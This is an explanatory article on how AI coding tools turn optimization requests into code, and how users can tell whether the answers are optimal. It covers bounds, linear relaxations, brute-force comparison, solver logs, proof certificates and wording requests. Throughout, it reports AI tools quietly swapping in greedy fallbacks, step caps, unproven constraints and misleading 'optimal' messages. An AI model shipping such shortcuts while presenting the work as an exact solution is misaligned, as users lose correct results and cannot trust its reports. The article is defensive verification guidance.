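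*The Kitchen Loop* cites two studies from 2025 with less consistent results. In one, 69% of professional developers carefully reviewed every change an agent made, but on unfamiliar tasks developers let the agent write the program and watched its outputs. Optimization is unfamiliar to most programmers, and a greedy routine's outputs look fine. In the other study, 36% of practitioners who used AI to generate code skipped quality assurance entirely, and 10% left it to the AI that had written the code.

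Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) acknowledged that people review production code more rigorously than internal or experimental code. A script that plans one department's rota is usually internal, at least at first.

Researchers who write their own programs resemble the typical user of a generated solver more closely, because they know their subject better than they know software. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed written accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly of people at American universities. Each respondent described one recent task, how they used an AI tool for it and how they decided the result was acceptable. The table gives the share of 506 accounts that mention each check. The last column is a judgment of whether the check would expose a greedy answer that satisfies every constraint.

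| Check | Share of accounts | Would it expose the greedy answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% | No |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% | Only if a better answer is easy to see |
| Read the code | 19.4% | Yes, if the reader knows that the rule can fail |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% | Seldom |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% | Yes, if the known result is better |
| Ran a test suite | 2.8% | Only if the tests include optimal values |
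| Asked another person | 2.0% | Yes, if that person knows optimization |

The most common checks are the least likely to help. Some respondents treated a plot as proof, and one said it was "literally visually validated". Users may react the same way to a chart of a rota, because it clearly shows overlaps and empty slots but not the other possible rotas. A map of a delivery tour is a partial exception, because a route that crosses itself can be shortened if distances are straight lines. A route without crossings may still not be the shortest.

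Mathematical work got more scrutiny. O'Brien and colleagues put 59 accounts in a category that includes setting up numerical optimization. In 34, the researcher described more than one check, and in only 7 did the researcher rely on running the code alone. Some researchers compared the results with textbook examples or published figures. But one respondent, whose function used "heavy math that I didn't fully understand, and didn't need to fully understand", accepted it after confirming that it returned the expected results.

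Respondents' confidence in their own checking rose with their confidence in the AI tool and in their ability to do the task alone. It did not depend on which checks they reported or how many. A user who trusts the tool may therefore feel sure of a greedy answer without doing anything that could reveal a better one. These findings rely on what respondents remembered and thought worth mentioning, so the true rates of checking may be higher.

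### Students in optimization courses

In one study, even students of optimization often reported suboptimal answers from AI tools. *Integrating Generative AI into Teaching Linear Programming* covers 35 students in an online operations management course in spring 2025. Their assignment had three problems with two variables each. They were asked to solve the problems by hand, then give them to an AI tool of their choice and refine its answers over at least three rounds of chat. The AI answers they reported were optimal in 57.1% of cases for the first problem, 25.9% for the second and 66.7% for the third.

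The tools usually stated the problem correctly but made mistakes solving it. On the third problem, several answers chose the point (5, 5), which makes 10x + 25y equal to 175 when the problem required at least 350. In one conversation, a student objected that (0, 24) was not valid, and the tool lowered its maximum revenue from 120 to 100. The student had noticed a violated constraint, which is easier to detect than a suboptimal answer.

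Many students just pasted the problem into the chat. Those who wrote more specific prompts and asked follow-up questions were more likely to get the right answer, though these questions sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The students' own hand-worked solutions were right only 42.9% to 62.9% of the time, so many had no reliable answer to compare with. These were chat answers to tiny problems, so the figures don't transfer to solver code. But a student can check a two-variable problem by drawing it and testing every corner, which nobody can do for a rota with thousands of variables.

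*Teaching Applied Optimization with Large Language Models* describes an earlier course at Carnegie Mellon University, in which 66 master's students used ChatGPT in fall 2023 and solved problems in Python with Gurobi. Requests for technical help with Python dropped significantly, and students became slightly better at framing problems. They did not spend more time analysing results, which includes reading the solver's status and gap, so easier coding apparently did not lead them to check these more. Some students spent the time they saved on other activities. About halfway through the course, after ChatGPT's inconsistent answers had frustrated students, the teachers emphasized that they would grade how critically students assessed those answers.

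### People who do read solver logs

No published study appears to have measured how often people check the solver status or optimality gap of AI-written code. The claim that users rarely notice a missing gap is therefore an inference from general studies of how people check code, from the weakness of ordinary tests, and from what the output leaves out. The inference is strongest for a plain greedy loop, which has no status or gap to inspect, and weaker for code that calls a solver, because the user may see the solver's own messages.

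Experienced optimization practitioners do look for the gap. Gurobi logs the incumbent, the bound and the gap as it runs, unless someone switches the log off. A person who reads that log every day would immediately find a greedy loop odd, because no log appears and a problem that normally takes minutes finishes in milliseconds.

The nearest published evidence for this reply is an anecdote, Timefold's *I vibe-coded an optimization model and my colleagues found all the holes*. An employee of Timefold, which sells scheduling software, used AI to build an optimization model and boasted about it to colleagues. The model ran without errors and looked plausible, but within about five minutes more experienced colleagues began to point out serious faults that the employee admits to not having known how to look for. The story shows how differently a beginner and an expert can see the same output. It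 doesn't show that experts spot a missing bound, because the faults were in the model, and Timefold has a commercial interest in the moral that expertise matters.

Language models are also most useful to people who could not have written the optimization code themselves, and these people are the least likely to have an expert's help. Even an organization's own expert has to see the program run or read its code to notice that the gap is missing. An expert who receives only the finished rota in a spreadsheet has neither the code nor a log to check.

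## How can a user find out whether the answer is optimal?

A user can prove that the answer isn't optimal by finding a better one, or that it is optimal by finding a bound equal to its value. The checks below are in order of increasing effort, and most of them can give only one of these proofs.

### Read the code

A text search through the file takes a few minutes, even for someone who can't follow every line.

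| Search for | What to check |
|---|---|
| `minimize`, `maximize`, `setObjective` | Without one of these, the code probably gives no solver an objective |
| `TimeLimit`, `max_time_in_seconds`, `max_iter`, `budget` | The search may stop before it finishes |
| `if n >` | The program may switch to another method on large inputs |
| `except`, `fallback`, `greedy` | A second routine may produce the answer |
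| `OPTIMAL`, `FEASIBLE`, `status` | The code may print the same message for both statuses |
| `MIPGap` | The code may have loosened the tolerance |
| "known", "dominance", "tight bound" | A comment may describe a limit that nobody has proved |

Caps on the number of steps are especially suspect. Wang and colleagues found them in about one in eight of the plain Python programs DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote under the efficiency prompt, and correct answers fell clearly on 42% of those problems.

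Symmetry-breaking constraints also need checking. They save time by excluding solutions that differ only by swapping interchangeable things. If Ben and Cal took the same time for every job, a rule that Ben's job number must be lower than Cal's would still leave an optimal assignment. With their actual hours, the rule excludes the 9-hour assignment and leaves those of 12, 15 and 21 hours, so the solver reports 12 as optimal. In the MiniZinc programs that Wang and colleagues tested, one constraint of this family was associated with worse results on 33% to 46% of the problems where it appeared, for all three models.

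A user can quickly spot a plain greedy loop by reading the code. Reading is much less reliable for finding a single wrong constraint in a long model, and it doesn't show how far the answer is from the optimum.

### Compute a bound by hand

For many problems, a user can calculate a bound with one line of arithmetic. For packing, the bound is the total weight divided by the capacity of a box, rounded up. The four items that Copilot's loop packed into three boxes weigh 20 in total, and each box holds 10, so two boxes might be enough. A user who then tries to fit them into two boxes finds the packing in seconds.

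The table applies bounds of this kind to greedy answers from earlier examples.

| Problem | Cheap bound | Greedy answer | Bound | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | Total weight ÷ capacity, rounded up | 3 boxes | 2 | 2 |
| Two machines | Total hours ÷ number of machines | 7 hours | 6 | 6 |
| Choosing sites | Districts ÷ most districts that one site covers, rounded up | 3 sites | 2 | 2 |
| Ana, Ben and Cal | Sum of the quickest time for each job | 12 hours | 7 | 9 |
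| Round trip | Half the sum of every town's two shortest links | 56 km | 30.5 | 46 |
| Knapsack (maximize) | Capacity × best value per unit of weight | 160 | 300 | 220 |

The round-trip bound works because a tour uses two links at every town, and adding them up over all the towns counts each link twice.

In the first three rows the bound equals the optimum, so an answer that matched it would be proven optimal. In the other three, even an optimal answer would leave a gap between it and the bound. The bound still limits how much the user could gain from more work. For example, no assignment can be more than five hours shorter than the 12-hour one.

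Bounds can be loose even on problems where they usually work. Three items of weight 6 total 18, which suggests two boxes of capacity 10, but no two of the items fit in one box, so the optimal answer is three. An answer that beats a correct bound has a different fault, such as a broken constraint or a wrong total.

### Solve the linear relaxation

Relaxing the exact model gives a better bound. The user or the AI tool declares the integer variables continuous and runs a linear solver such as GLOP, which comes with OR-Tools. This is usually far faster than solving the original problem.

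For the knapsack, the relaxation lowers the limit from 300 to 240. For the assignment of Ana, Ben and Cal, it gives 9, which is the optimum because the relaxation of an assignment problem always has a best solution in whole numbers. The greedy answer of 12 is a third above that.

This check still gives a valid bound if the model omits a rule, which is a common modelling error. The relaxation then permits more than it should, so the bound is weaker but still true. For example, if the model leaves out the rule that Ben isn't qualified for job 3, the bound of 9 is still valid, although the real optimum is 12. Adding a rule that the real problem doesn't have can make the bound false.

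### Compare with brute force on small cases

A program that tries every possibility is slow but easy to get right. This one finds the true minimum for a thousand random inputs of a few items each and compares it with the delivered function's result.

```python
from itertools import product
from random import randint

def brute_force(capacity, weights):
    n = len(weights)
    best = n
    for boxes in product(range(n), repeat=n):
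        loads = [0] * n
        for box, w in zip(boxes, weights):
            loads[box] += w
        if max(loads) <= capacity:
            best = min(best, len(set(boxes)))
    return best

for _ in range(1000):
    weights = [randint(1, 10) for _ in range(5)]
    if count_boxes(10, weights) != brute_force(10, weights):
        print("Not optimal:", weights)
        break
```

Copilot's loop fails this test almost immediately. One mismatch proves that the code is not an exact solver, and the user can send that example back to the AI tool.

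Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. First-fit decreasing, which packs the heaviest items first, is always optimal for five items or fewer, so it would pass every time. Its failures start at six items and are rare enough that a thousand random draws can easily miss them. Testing with eight or ten items helps, but the brute-force program is then too slow, so an exact solver has to supply the reference values.

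Small tests also miss the large-input branch of a program that changes its method with input size, as GPT-5.3-Codex's plain solver for the anti-magic square did. To test that branch, the user has to lower the threshold in the code so that small inputs go through it. The brute-force program should be based on the problem's written rules, not on the generated solver, or it may repeat any misreading in the solver.

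### Give the answer to an exact solver

An exact solver can find a better answer than the heuristic's, prove that the heuristic's answer is optimal, or calculate a bound on how far it is from the optimum. The solver needs a formal model of the problem, which an AI tool can often write even if its first program was greedy.

1. Fix every variable in the model to the heuristic's answer and solve. If the solver finds this infeasible, or reports a different value, either the answer or the model is wrong.
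2. Remove the fixed values and pass the same answer as a starting point, with `add_hint` in CP-SAT or the `Start` attribute in Gurobi.
3. Switch on the log, set a time limit and run the solver.
4. Read the incumbent, the bound and the gap.

Gurobi prints these three numbers in columns headed Incumbent, BestBd and Gap. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* gives a complete log for a minimization problem called mas76, which has 148 variables after simplification. The table shows the relevant lines.

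| Stage | Incumbent | Bound | Gap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the relaxation | 157,344.61 | none | none | A quick heuristic has found a feasible solution, of unknown quality |
| Relaxation solved | 157,344.61 | 38,893.90 | 75.3% | The solver now has a bound |
| Still at the first node | 41,203.60 | 38,893.90 | 5.61% | Heuristics have found much better solutions |
| A little later | 40,005.05 | 38,923.33 | 2.70% | This is the optimum, but the solver hasn't proved it |
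| End of the first node | 40,005.05 | 39,008.94 | 2.49% | Extra constraints have raised the bound |
| After 313,128 nodes | 40,005.05 | 40,005.05 | 0.00% | The solver has proved optimality |

A node is one case in the branch-and-bound search. In Gurobi's log, an H at the start of a line marks a solution found by a heuristic, and an asterisk marks one found by branching. The first solution's objective value is almost four times the optimum. Gurobi found the optimal solution within the first second and finished proving it optimal 4.8 seconds into the run.

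If the user had stopped the solver after the first node, the log would have shown that the optimum was at most 2.49% cheaper.

### Get a lower bound for a curved function

In global optimization, agreement among random restarts is no substitute for a bound. Take this function for x between −5 and 5:

f(x) = x² − 30 / (1 + 1000(x − 4.9)²)

About 97% of starting points lead to a local minimum near x = 0, where f is about −0.001. The lowest point is near x = 4.9, where f is about −5.99, but only starts above roughly 4.72 lead there. More than half the time, twenty random restarts all miss the lowest point and return the same wrong answer.

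An interval method calculates with whole ranges of values. For each piece of the range, it finds the smallest value x² can take and the largest value the fraction can take. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound on f at every point in that piece, including untested points.

| Piece | Smallest x² | Largest fraction | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 4.5 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
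| 4.5 to 5 | 20.25 | 30 | −9.75 |
| 4.5 to 4.75 | 20.25 | 1.28 | 18.97 |
| 4.75 to 5 | 22.56 | 30 | −7.44 |

After the first two rows, f might be as low as −9.75 somewhere above 4.5, so the solver has to search there. It splits that piece and runs a local search from x = 4.75, which reaches −5.99. It discards the first and third pieces because they can't contain a value that low, then keeps halving the last piece until the lower bound meets the best value found.

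Spatial branch-and-bound solvers usually get their bounds from relaxations instead. SCIP, a free solver, does this for nonlinear problems. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) explain in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* that SCIP needs the formulas written out in terms of functions it recognizes.

### Ask for a certificate

For some problems, a user who doesn't want to trust the solver can have it write out a proof that a separate program checks. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) divides an optimality claim into two parts. The solution proves that the value is reachable, but showing that nothing better exists requires a further proof.

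The three-item knapsack has a short certificate. Let a, b and c each equal 1 if its item is in the bag and 0 if it isn't.

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If C is out, the value is at most 160 | A and B together are worth 160 |
| 2 | If C is in, a + 2b ≤ 2 | The remaining capacity is 20; divide the weight rule by 10 |
| 3 | If C is in, a + b ≤ 1.5 | Add a ≤ 1 to step 2 and halve the result |
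| 4 | If C is in, a + b ≤ 1 | a + b is a whole number, so round down |
| 5 | If C is in, the value is at most 220 | C is worth 120, and the one other item at most 100 |
| 6 | The value is at most 220 | C is either in or out |

Steps 1 to 3 and step 5 combine inequalities, step 4 rounds, and step 6 joins two cases. VIPR, a certificate format for integer programs, allows only these three kinds of argument. A checker only has to confirm each line, so it can be much simpler than the solver that found the proof.

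SCIP 10, released in November 2025, can write VIPR certificates in a new mode that uses exact arithmetic. Hojny and colleagues say that nearly all other solvers for mixed-integer programs use rounded arithmetic and can't produce such certificates. SCIP's exact mode accepts only linear problems, and its certificates don't cover presolve, the simplifications that the solver makes before the search. On a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 runs to optimality, compared with 342 for the default mode, and took roughly ten times as long.

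Certificates can get very large. For a problem about families of sets, *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports 38 certificates that take up 14 GB, which the checker verified in 1,970 seconds of processor time. The researchers split the problem into 38 parts themselves, and the certificates don't prove that those parts cover the whole problem.

Solvers for pseudo-Boolean problems, in which every variable is 0 or 1, have a different proof format called VeriPB. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how such a proof ends. The solver logs its best solution, adds the constraint that any further solution must be better, and derives the contradiction 0 ≥ 1. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues (2025) added this kind of logging to the solvers RoundingSat and Sat4j and consider it practical. Their toolchain includes CakePB, a formally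 verified checker.

Most of the extra time goes into checking the proof. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) reports a median slowdown of 10.7% for writing VeriPB proofs, but checking a proof typically took almost six times as long as solving the problem. Proof support in general constraint programming is more experimental. The Glasgow Constraint Solver, a research system, had a May 2026 release that accompanies a paper on VeriPB proofs.

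A certificate can also cover changes to a model. AI agents can rewrite an integer program to make it faster, and a mistake may remove the optimum. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that accepts a rewrite only with a proof that every feasible solution of either model has a counterpart in the other that is at least as good, so both models must have the same optimal value. The checker would reject a rewrite that fixes Ana on job 1, because the 9-hour assignment would have no counterpart of 9 hours or less.

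The checker accepted agent-written versions of all 240 problems in a standard benchmark, taking a median of 0.3 seconds, and rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates in a separate test. It compares two models, so it can't show that the original model matches what the user wanted.

### Word the request so that a shortcut is visible

The following request covers the substitutions that researchers have seen:

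> Write a model for OR-Tools CP-SAT and leave the search to the solver. Include only the constraints I list. If you add a bound, a symmetry rule or a fixed value, prove in a comment that it cannot remove the optimum. Do not write a fallback. If OR-Tools is missing or the solver finds no solution, raise an error. Set no limit on time, steps or problem size unless I pass one in. Return the objective value, the bound, the gap and the solver status, and print "optimal" only when the status is OPTIMAL.

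CP-SAT works only with whole numbers, so for continuous quantities the user should name a solver such as HiGHS, SCIP or Gurobi. Stating an expected running time also helps, because it makes the AI tool less likely to add its own time limit.

The clauses on fallbacks, limits and a missing solver come from Wang and colleagues, who added them to their CP-SAT prompt in response to what the models did. The researchers don't report how often the models followed the clauses or how each clause affected the error rate. Their prompt didn't ask for a bound or a status, so that part of the request is untested.

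The difference between Narula and colleagues' results and Catir and colleagues' results suggests that asking for a specific solver is safer than asking for a general property such as completeness. The request also has to rule out every kind of limit, because code that obeys a ban on time limits can still cap the number of steps.

Vendors' advice doesn't always ask for the bound. Gurobi's *A deeper look* suggests a template in which the AI model writes the problem in mathematical notation, builds and solves it, then displays the solution, the objective value and the decision variables. A user can then compare the written constraints with the real rules before trusting any number. But the template doesn't mention the bound, the gap or the status, and Gurobi reports no measurement of how well it works.

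Even a perfect request doesn't replace the checks. Its main benefit is that a missing bound or status becomes easy to see.

### "Exact solving is too slow"

Exact solvers sometimes fail to solve a problem in the time available. With default settings, SCIP 10 solved integer programs within 90 minutes in 888 of 1,046 runs, but Hojny and colleagues had chosen problems that earlier versions could already solve. In the benchmark used for the exact-mode comparison, SCIP attempted 240 problems three times each, and its default mode succeeded in 342 of the 720 runs, fewer than half.

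An unfinished run still gives the user more than a heuristic does. A solver that starts from the greedy answer can't end with a worse one, and it adds a bound on how good any answer could be. If the gap between the answer and the bound is 1% after a minute of search, the user may reasonably stop there. A gap of 40% leaves open whether the answer is close to optimal.

Heuristics and exact methods also work well together. Ihalainen and colleagues added local search to a method that repeatedly calls an exact optimizer, with a one-hour limit per problem. With Gurobi as the optimizer, the method solved 951 of 1,786 problems without local search and 17 more with it. With SCIP's exact mode, it solved 762, and 44 more with local search.

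A heuristic alone is still the sensible choice when an answer is needed in milliseconds or the problem is too large for a solver to load. The program can then print a bound that is quick to compute next to its answer.

### What a gap of zero leaves open

A zero gap shows only that the answer is optimal for the model as written. If a program unnecessarily requires the travelling purchaser to visit every town, it can report OPTIMAL for a trip that costs more than it needs to.

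Besides the tolerance on the gap, solvers allow small errors in the variables and constraints. By default, Gurobi accepts 0.00001 as a whole number. Suppose a model says that a warehouse can ship at most 1,000,000 × y units, where y is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. With y at 0.00001, a "closed" warehouse can ship 10 units for almost none of its opening cost. Gurobi has settings that reduce these errors but recommends rescaling or reformulating the model for a lasting fix. Replacing 1,000,000 with the most the warehouse could really ship would reduce the amount it can ship while "closed".

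Bugs sometimes cause solvers to report a wrong result as optimal. SAS's *Problem Note 70740* (2024) describes a fault in which a SAS integer-programming tool could return the wrong solution after reaching its time limit. Users could spot the error in the log, because the objective value of the best solution didn't lie between the printed incumbent and bound. SAS had no workaround and issued a software update.

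An easy test is to solve the model twice, with and without presolve, or to run it in a second solver. If the two optimal values differ by more than the tolerances allow, at least one is wrong. In one bug report, the free solver HiGHS reported an optimal value of 0 for a model with the default settings and about 668 million for the same model with presolve switched off. If the values agree, the model itself may still contain an error.

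Such errors appear to be rare. When Ihalainen and colleagues used proof logging on their benchmark of 1,786 problems, they found Gurobi wrongly claiming optimality nine times, on four problems. They also found four wrong results from SCIP's exact mode, which is free of rounding error by design but can still have bugs.
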